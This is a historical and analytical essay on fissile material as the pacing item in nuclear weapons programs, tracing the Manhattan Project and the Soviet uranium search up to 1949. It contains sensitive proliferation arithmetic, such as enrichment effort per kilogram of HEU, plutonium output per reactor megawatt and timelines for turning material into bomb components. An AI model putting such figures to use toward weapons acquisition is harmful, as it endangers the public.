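# Fissile Material Production as the Pacing Item in Nuclear Weapons Programs

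## What a first bomb needs, and what it means for material to set the pace

Fissile material is material that can sustain a bomb's explosive chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Every nuclear weapon needs it, from the first crude devices to modern thermonuclear warheads (Friess, Kütt and colleagues 2025, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*). Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and a tenth, South Africa, built six in the 1980s and later dismantled them.

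Most accounts of how these countries got the bomb say that physicists and engineers worked out a design fairly quickly, then had to wait while very large plants made enough uranium or plutonium for it. In these accounts, the material was the pacing item, the part of a project that finishes last and so sets the completion date. Arms control relies heavily on this belief, and inspectors and export officials concentrate on the plants that make fissile material. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report to the US Congress, gives the usual reason, that making the material is the most difficult step and, short of a test explosion, the most visible.

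### Two routes from uranium ore

A bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these split other nuclei. Uranium-235 does this readily, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form, or isotope, of the element that tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Natural uranium therefore cannot explode. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so it cannot be mined.

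On the uranium route, a country mines and refines ore, turns the uranium into a gas, and feeds the gas to an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) when that share reaches 20%, and weapons usually use about 90%. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so practical enrichment methods exploit the very small difference in their mass, as John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). One pass through a centrifuge, the machine that modern plants use, enriches the gas so little that operators link hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in chains.

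On the plutonium route, the country turns refined ore into metal fuel and loads it into a production reactor, run mainly to make plutonium. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and changes within days into plutonium-239. A second plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) rates this separation as easier than enrichment, since plutonium and uranium are different elements and established chemical methods can separate them. But used fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

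Neither route depends on the other. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a country can make plutonium without enriching anything. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025), in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, looked at ten national programs and found that some pursued both routes, some took only one, and some switched. They also point out that an enrichment plant is easier to hide than a reactor, because satellites can detect a reactor's cooling towers and waste heat. Both routes begin with uranium, however, so a country that cannot find or buy ore cannot start either.

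### How much is enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. Its benchmark is the "significant quantity," the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For HEU, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or about 27 kilograms of metal at 93% enrichment.

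These numbers allow for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that will sustain a chain reaction. They are also not minimum amounts for a bomb, although the Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) treats them as such. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, at member states' expense. The 8 kilograms is thus partly a budgetary number, which matters to historians who use it to date when a country had "enough".

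As a rule of thumb, a reactor burning natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat. The physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak give this rule in a 2002 book, which the blogger Milan quotes in *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*. A 100-megawatt reactor at full power therefore makes about 100 grams a day, or 8 kilograms in 80 days.

The first American reactor at Hanford ran at 250 megawatts and made about 100 kilograms a year, slightly more than the 91 the rule predicts. The first Soviet production reactor fell short of the rule. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010), its operators raised its power from 100 megawatts to as much as 170–190 in winter and got up to 130–140 grams a day, or roughly three-quarters of a gram per megawatt per day. At that rate, the 80 days become about 107.

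The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of enriching uranium and allows comparison between plants of any type. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares enrichment to pumping water, where the same power can lift a lot of water a little way or a little water a long way. Similarly, a plant can enrich a lot of uranium slightly, for reactor fuel, or a little uranium greatly, for a bomb. By Holdren's figures, producing one kilogram of 93% HEU takes 202 SWU and 232 kilograms of natural uranium, assuming that the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. So 25 kilograms of HEU takes 25 × 202, or about 5,000 SWU, and nearly 6 tonnes of natural uranium. (If the 25 kilograms counts only the uranium-235, as the IAEA does, the effort rises to about 5,400 SWU.) Holdren also estimates that a single large power reactor needs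 some 146,000 SWU every year, so the enrichment for one bomb is about 3.5% of that.

Most of that effort comes early. Enriching uranium to 5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, takes 71% of the work needed to reach 93%, and enriching it to 60% takes about 97%. A country with a stock of reactor fuel and a working enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than one would guess from the 5% figure.

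The 80 days and the 5,000 SWU apply to plants that already exist, and building them takes far longer than running them. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces a US government laboratory's averages for past programs, in which reprocessing took ten years from the start of work to significant output and centrifuge enrichment took fourteen. He distrusts these averages because they mix rich industrial states with poor ones and early programs with later ones that faced stricter export controls. Even so, if material does set the pace, it must be mostly because the plants take so long to build and get working.

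### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project, so delaying any task on it delays the whole project. The idea grew out of work at the chemical company DuPont between late 1956 and early 1959. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that they called it the "main chain", and that the developers of a similar method, PERT, came up with the better name, "critical path". Float, or slack, is the time a task can slip before the finish date moves, as defined in *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. Tasks on the critical path normally have no float, so losing a day on one delays the project by a day, according to GAO's glossary.

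Suppose a country puts two teams to work on the same day. One builds the plants, which takes 48 months, and runs them for another 12 to collect enough material for a bomb. The other settles the design and makes and tests the non-nuclear parts, which takes 36 months. When both have finished, preparing the material and assembling the device takes 3 more months. The numbers are invented, and the table gives them in months from the start.

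| What happens | Material ready | Weapon work ready | Device ready | Wait from material to device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 60 | 36 | 63 | 3 |
| Weapon work runs 12 months late | 60 | 48 | 63 | 3 |
| Plants run 12 months late | 72 | 36 | 75 | 3 |
| Weapon work runs 30 months late | 60 | 66 | 69 | 9 |
| Country buys material in month 6 | 6 | 36 | 39 | 33 |

In the plan, the critical path runs through the plants, and the weapon team has 24 months of float. Its work can slip by that much without delaying the first bomb, whereas any delay at the plants delays the bomb by the same amount. If the weapon work slips by more than 24 months, it becomes the pacing item. It also becomes the pacing item if the country buys its material abroad, even if the weapon team stays on schedule. The pacing item depends on the program's schedule, and it can change without any change in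 the country's skill at designing bombs.

Float also affects how managers run the design work. A manager who knows that the plants will take five years has little reason to hurry the designers, and may hire them late or give them few staff. Design and material production would then finish together, and a later observer might conclude that they were equally hard, when design took that long only because no one had hurried it.

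### The claim and its rivals

Specialists largely agree that material is the main obstacle. In *Fissile materials*, Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues call access to it "the main technical barrier", and the Office of Technology Assessment ranks it as the hardest of three stages, ahead of making the weapon and fitting it to a delivery system. But a difficult or expensive task can still finish early. The historical cases can test a narrower claim, that the tasks needed to produce enough HEU or plutonium took longer than those needed to prove a design and make the parts, so a faster weapon team would not have produced a bomb sooner.

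Sagan reviews an early set of estimates, made in 1977 by a team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, of how long a country would need to build a first bomb. The team gave one year to a country that already had access to fissile material, four to a country with a reactor but no reprocessing plant, and six or more to a country starting from nothing. By these estimates, the plants that produce fissile material account for most of the time. The estimates are rough because they rest on American experience and assume that every government would be as competent and work as urgently as the American one. Sagan also points out an error in the four-year estimate, which has the country making plutonium metal before the reprocessing plant that would supply the plutonium is finished.

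Material does not always set the pace. Al-Monitor (2022) described it as normally "the long pole" in making a bomb, the slowest and most visible part, but reported that for Iran it had become the shortest. By then Iran had made more than 43 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about one significant quantity of uranium-235. Enriching it to 90% might take a couple of weeks, compared with several months to make even a crude weapon.

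The first rival explanation is that political decisions set the pace. A program may take twenty years because its leaders hesitated for fifteen. Sagan cites Egypt in the 1960s, where President Nasser gave the nuclear program little money or priority, partly because its head was an ally of his main rival. Sagan is equally critical of scholars who leave out fissile material. One widely used dataset, built from proxies such as steel output and experience with research reactors, rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which had a reactor and had separated plutonium from its fuel. North Korea tested a bomb five years later.

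At least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 failed outright, and most of the successful ones took much longer than expected, according to the summary of Jacques Hymans's *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (2012). Hymans, a political scientist, argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that if technical difficulty were the deciding factor, the early projects should have been slow and often failed, and the later ones, with more knowledge to draw on, should have been quick, but the opposite happened. He attributes most of the slowdown to how the projects were organized, with rulers managing their scientists through fear and greed, in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus's *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen*.

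This serious argument contradicts the claim less directly than it seems to. Bad management can cause delays at the enrichment plant, in which case material still finishes last and management explains why. Export controls on enrichment and reprocessing equipment also tightened over the same decades, which would slow material production in later programs. Sagan also notes that North Korea, which fits Hymans's picture of a badly run regime, still made its material and tested a bomb.

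Others would point to practical weapon-making skill. Carnegie grants that most states could draw up a workable blueprint, but Iraq spent several years on the non-nuclear parts without success before the 1991 Gulf War. Official timelines tend to leave this problem out. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn HEU or plutonium metal into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and plutonium still in used fuel in one to three months. These estimates cover only the final step, for a state that already has the workshops, has staff who have rehearsed the processes, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts.

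### Three tests

One way to choose between these explanations is to count the months between the day a country had enough material for a bomb and the day its first device was ready. A wait of a few months fits the claim. A wait of years counts against it, unless the leaders had put the work on hold. Sagan recommended research on this interval and warned that firm dates are scarce and that governments differ in urgency. The starting date also depends on whether a bomb is assumed to need 8 or 4 kilograms, which shifts it by only 40 days at a 100-megawatt reactor but by 160 at a 25-megawatt one. The end date is uncertain too, because the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent team could trust a simple bomb without exploding one, so a first test may come well after the first usable weapon.

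Money and labor are a second kind of evidence. Grape and colleagues attribute about 80% of the Manhattan Project's cost to material. A very expensive plant can still finish on time, but spending reflects what managers believed. The DuPont method shortened a project by paying extra to speed up jobs on the critical path, starting with the one where saving a day cost least, and a government in a hurry has reason to do much the same. Heavy spending on several plants at once, when one would be enough, suggests that its managers expected to be waiting for material.

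The third test is to look at countries that had a weapon design or the fissile material, but not both. If material sets the pace, a country with a sound design and no plants to produce material should be stuck for years, and a country that obtains the material should be able to finish in something like Wohlstetter's one year. Many apparent cases are no help. Of the nine countries that his team credited with full access to fissile material in 1977, only South Africa went on to build weapons, and most of the others didn't because their governments did not try. The useful cases are countries whose governments were working toward a bomb and had only the design or only the material.

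## The United States, 1942–1945: the plants and the laboratory

The Manhattan Project built its plants and designed its bombs at the same time, starting both from almost nothing. President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, less than four weeks after physicists ran the first chain reaction and when chemists had seen pure plutonium only as a microscopic sample. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime scientific research, told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 but probably not before. The first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after that period ended.

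### The plants

In November 1942 the project's managers dropped the centrifuge and decided to take three other methods directly from the laboratory to factory scale. Two separated uranium-235: calutrons did it with magnets, and gaseous diffusion did it by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. The third was the production reactor. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, later explained the decision in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). He wrote that the managers had expected at least one method to fail. None did, but none worked so well that he could safely abandon the others.

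The United States built its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and its reactors at Hanford, Washington. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and built the bombs. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history, gives the dates for each site.

| Site | Work began | First useful output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge (calutrons) | February 1943 | February 1944: 200 grams of uranium at 12% | 12 |
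| K-25, Oak Ridge (gaseous diffusion) | June 1943 | March 1945: partly enriched uranium for Y-12 | 21 |
| S-50, Oak Ridge (thermal diffusion) | June 1944 | March 1945: slightly enriched uranium for Y-12 | 9 |
| Hanford (first reactor and reprocessing) | August 1943 | February 1945: first plutonium reaches Los Alamos | 17 |
| Los Alamos, uranium bomb | April 1943 | February 1945: final design | 22 |
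| Los Alamos, plutonium bomb | April 1943 | July 1945: successful test | 27 |

Y-12's 200 grams contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of the IAEA's 25-kilogram benchmark, so calling the amount useful is generous. Groves had wanted the first 96 calutron tanks running by 1 July 1943, less than five months after groundbreaking, even though engineers were still changing the tank design. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnets. When operators started the first group of calutrons that fall, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils short-circuited, and Groves shut the group down on 15 December. The first four groups did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

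K-25 had a worse problem, because no one could make a good enough barrier. Contractors kept putting up the half-mile-long building while other teams looked for one. In late summer 1943 Groves cut the plant's task from making bomb-grade uranium to making partly enriched uranium, which Y-12 would enrich further. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, pointed out to Groves that the Navy was already building a small plant that used heat to enrich uranium. Groves had a larger copy, S-50, built beside the K-25 power station, which could supply the steam. By the spring of 1945 the three plants were working in sequence, and HEU finally began to accumulate fast enough to promise a bomb that summer.

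At Hanford, DuPont was so short of labor and blueprints in 1943 that it stopped work on the reprocessing plants to concentrate on the first reactor. Operators started that reactor on 27 September 1944, but within hours its power began to fall because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. DuPont's engineers had built many more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and the extra fuel overcame the effect. A second reactor first ran with a full load on 17 December, according to captions in a photographic record from the Department of Energy (2013). Workers removed the first batch of used fuel on Christmas Day, and the first plutonium reached Los Alamos on 2 February 1945.

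The amount of material these plants had to make also kept changing, because it depended on the weapon designers' calculations. In the fall of 1942 Oppenheimer's group doubled its estimate of the material needed for one bomb. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb might need three times as much as earlier estimates. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12.

### Money, people and time

The Brookings Institution has published the project's spending through the end of 1945, and in April 1945 Groves gave Stimson the number of workers at each site.

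| Site | Spending to end of 1945 | Share | Workers, April 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% | 79,000 |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 6,500 |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 6,100 |
| Everything else | $237 million | 13% | |
| Total | $1,890 million | | |

At Oak Ridge, K-25 cost $512 million, Y-12 $478 million and S-50 $16 million. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, notes that nearly three-quarters of the project's total cost was for building things and the rest for running them. Brookings divides the wartime cost by the four bombs made and gets $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but this average is a poor guide to the cost of a fifth bomb, because the government was buying a system that could go on making them.

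The workforce figures for April 1945 understate the labor Hanford required, because construction there was nearly over. About 50,000 people had lived there in the summer of 1944. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) gives the whole project's peak employment as 125,310, in June 1944. Hanford lost about 20% of its construction workers every month and Oak Ridge 17%, so managers constantly had to replace them. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Los Alamos is barely visible on his graph of employment by site.

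But these shares do not show how long each job took, because jobs done at the same time add to the total cost without necessarily adding to the schedule. Los Alamos used 4% of the money and took 27 months to reach its first test, while K-25 used 27% and took 21 months to produce anything. If Los Alamos had needed another six months at its average rate of spending, its share of the cost would have risen by less than one percentage point, but the plutonium bomb would have been half a year late. Some of the money also went to backups, such as $27 million for heavy-water plants in case the graphite in the Hanford reactors proved unsuitable.

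Spending is better evidence for the second of the three tests, what the managers expected to be waiting for. They built several plants for the same purpose, and they paid early. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, posted the monthly totals in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. By the end of that year the project had spent $1.3 billion, about two-thirds of what it would spend by the end of 1945, and Los Alamos had not yet received any plutonium from Hanford. This suggests that Groves and his colleagues expected the material to be ready last. In mid-1944, however, they had reason to start worrying about the weapon as well.

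### The plutonium setback

Los Alamos had planned to use both materials in the same simple design, the gun-type weapon. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of weapon engineering, gave low priority to implosion, the harder alternative. In the spring of 1944 the laboratory began to receive plutonium from a small pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which DuPont had insisted on building despite the general decision to skip pilot plants. The physicist Emilio Segrè found that reactor-made plutonium contained too much plutonium-240, an unwanted isotope that would set off a gun-type weapon too early. On 17 July Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun. Without the pilot reactor, it might not have learned of the problem until February 1945, when the first Hanford plutonium arrived.

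Hanford's first reactor was then about ten weeks from starting up, and no one had a bomb design that could use the plutonium it would make. The gun type still worked for uranium, but *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr 2021), a history of the first test by a Los Alamos historian, explains that it used uranium very inefficiently and that Oak Ridge could not make enough to follow one bomb quickly with another. Norman Ramsey, a physicist at the laboratory, warned at the time that these bombs would become available too rarely to have much military effect.

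Oppenheimer therefore reorganized the laboratory. On 20 July he ordered "all possible priority" for implosion, and on 14 August he formally created two new divisions to work on it. That fall James Conant, one of the project's senior scientific managers, sent Los Alamos every scientist Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare and hired all the civilian machinists he could find. The Army added enlisted men with technical training.

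In critical-path terms, managers had treated implosion as a job with plenty of float and now treated it as one with none. The 27 months in the table include more than a year when few people worked on implosion. Once it had first call on the laboratory's staff, the work took about eleven months.

Groves gave the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, a new timetable on 7 August 1944. He promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, one or two more by the end of that year, and implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. The uranium forecast, made a year ahead, was almost exactly right. It depended mainly on how fast Oak Ridge could enrich uranium, which engineers could estimate even while the plants were malfunctioning. The implosion forecast depended on solving scientific problems, and it was at least two weeks too early, perhaps three months.

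### July 1945

The plutonium and the device were ready at almost the same time. Los Alamos settled on an implosion design in March 1945 and scheduled a test for 4 July. In April, Groves told Stimson that he should have enough plutonium for the test in early July. According to a biographer of Groves, in remarks published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves had begun to see in early 1945 roughly when he would have enough for a test and for a usable bomb.

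The weapon work was running late. In his April memorandum Groves admitted that "scientific difficulties", which his staff had not yet solved, had ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb in late spring. In the week of the test the laboratory still had too few sound explosive castings for both the real device and a rehearsal copy without plutonium. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, spent most of a night repairing faulty castings by hand. The plutonium core arrived at the test site at about 6 p.m. on 12 July. Two days later the laboratory fired the rehearsal copy, and the first results suggested that the real device would fail.

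Oppenheimer and Groves went ahead with the test anyway. The Potsdam conference was about to begin, and Carr writes that officials thought President Harry Truman needed to know, before negotiating with Stalin, whether the United States had a working bomb. The Trinity test took place on 16 July and released energy equal to 18,600 tons of TNT.

The first of the three tests is the wait from material to device, which was two weeks or less, about as short as it could be. (Trinity used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so counting from the IAEA's 8 kilograms would put the starting date too late.) So short a wait fits the claim that material set the pace, but it would also fit a project in which the two tasks finished together, which is closer to what happened. The weapon team had almost no slack in July 1945. If the scientific problems had taken another two months, the plutonium would have been ready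 before the rest of the bomb.

A faster weapon team might have produced a plutonium bomb sooner. Groves told Stimson that each bomb would need more material because of the unsolved difficulties, so the designers' delays partly explain why there was not "enough" plutonium until July. Had they solved these problems by the spring, they could have tested a device with less plutonium, and Los Alamos was receiving it in quantity from May. But the gain would probably have been weeks, since Hanford delivered its first plutonium only in February. The American plutonium bomb is the strongest case for the view that design can set the date, and even here design accounts for a small part of the total time.

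### The uranium bomb

The uranium bomb is a much clearer case of fissile material setting the schedule. Los Alamos froze its design in February 1945, then waited more than five months for Oak Ridge to make enough highly enriched uranium. Finishing the design earlier would not have made the bomb ready sooner unless the design also used less uranium.

The laboratory did not test the uranium bomb at full scale before it was used. Carr's technical explanation is that the staff had tested every component and thought failure extremely unlikely. The supply of HEU was another good reason not to test. Groves expected a second uranium bomb only by the end of the year, so a full-scale test in the summer would have used up the first bomb's uranium and delayed an attack for months. A plutonium test meant much less delay, because Groves expected to have enough plutonium for another bomb within weeks.

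Groves (1945) wrote in *Plan of Operations* on 24 July that the uranium bomb should be ready between 1 and 10 August. Its last components had reached Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew, by 30 July. Bad weather then delayed the attack for several days. On 6 August an American bomber dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, immediately killing about 70,000 people, and three days later another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, killing about 40,000.

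The United States does not strictly meet the third test, because it worked on both design and material throughout. But for those five months it had a uranium design it trusted and had to wait for enough uranium to use it. From February 1945 it also had some plutonium and no proven way to use it, but not yet enough for a bomb, so the reverse case, with enough material but no proven design, barely arose.

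Wellerstein offers wartime Germany as another example. He thinks German physicists were not far behind in their understanding, and that they failed to build a bomb because they never reached industrial production. This is probably right, but Germany had neither a design nor the material, so its case cannot show which would have taken longer.

### The third bomb

After Trinity, the number of bombs depended almost entirely on the plants. On 10 August Groves (1945) told Marshall that the project had gained four days in manufacturing the next plutonium bomb and would ship its final components from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August. He said the bomb, previously due for delivery after 24 August, would be ready for use in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. The Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023) recounts Marshall's note on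 the memorandum that no one was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. Japan surrendered on 14 August. If it had fought on, the United States could have dropped a third bomb eight or nine days after Nagasaki.

More bombs would have followed at a steady rate. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945) had forecast three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December. On 13 August one of his assistants, Colonel L. E. Seeman, told General John Hull, who was planning operations in the Pacific, to count on about three a month, and possibly seven in all by the end of October. In *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*, Wellerstein (2012) reproduces the transcript of their telephone call.

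These forecasts are close to what the reactors could supply. At 100 kilograms of plutonium a year each, Hanford's three reactors would make about 25 kilograms a month, enough for four bombs of Trinity's size. But production fell after Japan's surrender.

Designers could still get more bombs from the same material. Groves was planning to put Oak Ridge's uranium into implosion bombs, starting with one in September, because these needed less of it than the gun type. He also considered a bomb that combined uranium and plutonium, which would have slightly increased the number of bombs available by mid-October. He put that off, partly because a new design might bring new difficulties, and because changing over after 1 August would initially have delayed production by ten days. After Trinity, Oppenheimer had proposed reworking the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb into several implosion bombs.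 Wellerstein notes that Groves refused because it would have taken too long.

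## The Soviet Union, 1942–1949: the search for uranium

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after its spies had sent home a description of the American plutonium bomb. For most of that time it knew of a design that worked but had no plutonium, so it shows a country waiting for material better than the Manhattan Project does. The Americans had largely avoided a uranium shortage because they could draw on ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. David Holloway, who wrote the first comprehensive history of the Soviet project, makes this point in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

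### How little there was

Russian miners began digging radioactive ore in 1908 at Tiuia-Muiun, in what is now Kyrgyzstan, but the mine's owners wanted radium and had little use for the uranium. The mine closed in 1936 after miners struck groundwater (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). Geologists found a second deposit in 1927 at Taboshar, in northern Tajikistan, but its ore was so poor that the state mined it only on and off. By the end of 1940, when physicists wanted the uranium itself, the Academy of Sciences' uranium commission had 1.5 tons of it. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the bomb project, sent young colleagues to buy uranium nitrate from photographic shops in Leningrad, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*.

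The German invasion stopped this work in June 1941. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and a few months later Kurchatov took charge of it. He asked for 200 tons of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, he had 700 grams of uranium powder left over from before the war. This was probably his own laboratory's stock, and the 1.5 tons was probably the whole country's stock in every chemical form.

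Figures for 1945 differ even more, mostly because they give the weights of different materials. According to Medvedev, even good ore was about 0.1% uranium. The concentrate that the first processing plant made from it was 40% uranium, and pure oxide is about 85%. Mellor reports that in spring 1945 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, counted 430 tons of available ore. At 0.1%, that would contain less than half a ton of uranium, and ore ten times as rich would contain about 4 tons. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Kurchatov's laboratory had 7 tons of oxide by May 1945, which is about 6 tons of uranium, or 3% of what he had asked for.

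### The Central Asian mines

In November 1942 the State Defense Committee, the small group around Stalin that ran the war, ordered officials to start mining uranium at Taboshar. By May 1943 a converted factory was making 4 tons of concentrate a year, containing 1.6 tons of uranium. At that rate, producing Kurchatov's 200 tons would have taken 125 years.

The committee then ordered 450 students to spend their holidays working at the mine, but this helped little because proper mines still had to be built. Geologists found more deposits, but these lay 100 to 450 kilometers from the processing plant, along mountain paths. A donkey could carry 75 to 100 kilograms. Producing a ton of concentrate took about 2,000 tons of ore, or at least 20,000 donkey loads. Few people volunteered for the work, and at the end of 1944 the entire Soviet uranium industry employed about 500 people.

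The Soviet Union also tried to buy uranium from the United States. In January 1943 its purchasing agent ordered more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds, which American officials refused because uranium was on their list of critical materials. Groves had the order approved because he thought a refusal would hint at the American project, and he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union received about 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds, too little to make much difference.

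In December 1944 Stalin gave the mines to the NKVD, which ran the labor camps. Its chief, Lavrenty Beria, already wanted control of the whole bomb project. The NKVD sent in deported Crimean Tatars and selected prisoners with experience in mining or chemistry. By August 1945, 2,295 prisoners worked for its new mining organization, Combine No. 6. By 1950 the Combine had 18,000 workers, including 7,210 prisoners.

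Forced labor solved the shortage of miners, but the ore was as poor as before. The Combine processed about 10,000 tons of ore in 1945 to make 7 tons of concentrate. In 1947 it processed 176,000 tons to make 66 tons, about half as much concentrate per ton of ore. Medvedev says the 1947 concentrate was enough for almost 25 tons of metal. If earlier concentrate was similar, Central Asia had supplied about 35 tons of metal by the end of 1947, less than the experimental reactor needed.

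### What the search teams found

In March 1945 Beria proposed sending teams into Germany to look for atomic technology and its creators. Close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went, at a time when Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. One group found about 340 kilograms of uranium metal in Vienna. Another found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at an Auer company plant in Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Auer was the main German producer of uranium metal.

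Two physicists, Yulii Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went looking for more uranium. In Berlin they learned that a company had shipped several hundred tons of it, and military counterintelligence got the name of the destination, Neustadt, out of one of the company's managers. Germany had about 20 towns called Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, the physicists at first saw only barrels of lead in a tannery warehouse, but the barrels next to them held more than 100 tons of uranium oxide.

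Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the teams had brought back a total of 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. Oleynikov considers this consistent with the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt, but those add up to only a little over 200 tons. Either the estimates for the two sites are low or smaller finds made up the rest. Since the oxide is 85% uranium, the 300 tons contained at most about 250 tons of the metal.

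The Soviet Union could have found much more uranium in Germany. American troops had briefly held an area due to become part of the Soviet zone and removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide before they left. American aircraft had also bombed the Oranienburg plant on Groves's orders.

### Czechoslovakia and Saxony

By the end of 1943 Groves controlled two of the three known sources of uranium, in the Belgian Congo and Canada. The third was the old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which Soviet troops occupied in August 1945, soon after Hiroshima, according to Britain's Historical Association. In 1946 British intelligence learned that a ten-ton wagon of ore was leaving the Jáchymov area for a Soviet metal plant every ten days, as Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist, recalls in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*. That is about 365 tons of ore a year, which probably contained only a few tons of uranium unless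 the ore was exceptionally rich.

The most important source was on the German side of the same mountains, in Saxony. Soviet-led prospectors began searching there in September 1945, and the first mines produced 17.2 tons of uranium in 1946, according to the chronology of Wismut, the company the Soviet Union set up to run them. Nuclear Risks' *Wismut region, Germany* gives 145 tons for 1947 and over 1,000 tons for 1950. It describes the 145 tons as ore, but this must mean the uranium in the ore, since Central Asia was processing more than a thousand times that weight of rock.

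Germany supplied labor on the same scale. *URANIUM MINES*, a January 1948 newspaper report from Berlin archived by Papers Past, put the workforce in Saxony at nearly 100,000 people. Medvedev counts almost 50,000 German prisoners of war in the Saxon and Czechoslovak mines that year. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that by 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people. About half worked in prospecting and mining, and fewer than one in six worked at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium center combined. The Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people at its peak.

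| Source or use | Tons of uranium |
|---|---|
| Central Asia, to the end of 1947 | about 35 |
| Seized in Germany and Austria, 1945 | up to 250 |
| Saxony, 1946 and 1947 | about 160 |
| Load of the experimental reactor, F-1 | 46 |
| Load of the first production reactor, A-1 | 120–150 |

Loewe-Hannatzsch (2020), in *Environmental policy in uranium ore mining at SAG/SDAG Wismut in the GDR*, writes that East German uranium made the quick development of the Soviet bomb possible. This is true of the stock seized in 1945, but the Saxon mines started too late to contribute much uranium to the experimental reactor. They supplied some of the production reactor's first load and mattered most for later reactors.

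### A year saved?

The usual estimate is that the seized uranium saved the Soviet Union a year. It comes from Kurchatov, and Khariton reported it decades later. Oleynikov applies it to the uranium found in May and June 1945 and to the project as a whole. Holloway applies it to the Neustadt find and to building the first experimental reactor. These are different claims, because a year's delay to the first reactor would not necessarily have delayed the bomb by a year.

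According to the mining figures, without the seized stock the Soviet Union would have had roughly 25 to 30 tons of newly mined uranium by the end of 1946 and about 195 by the end of 1947, plus whatever Jáchymov supplied. On paper, the mines alone could therefore have filled both reactors by mid-1948, when the production reactor started, and the seized uranium would have saved only a few months on the experimental one.

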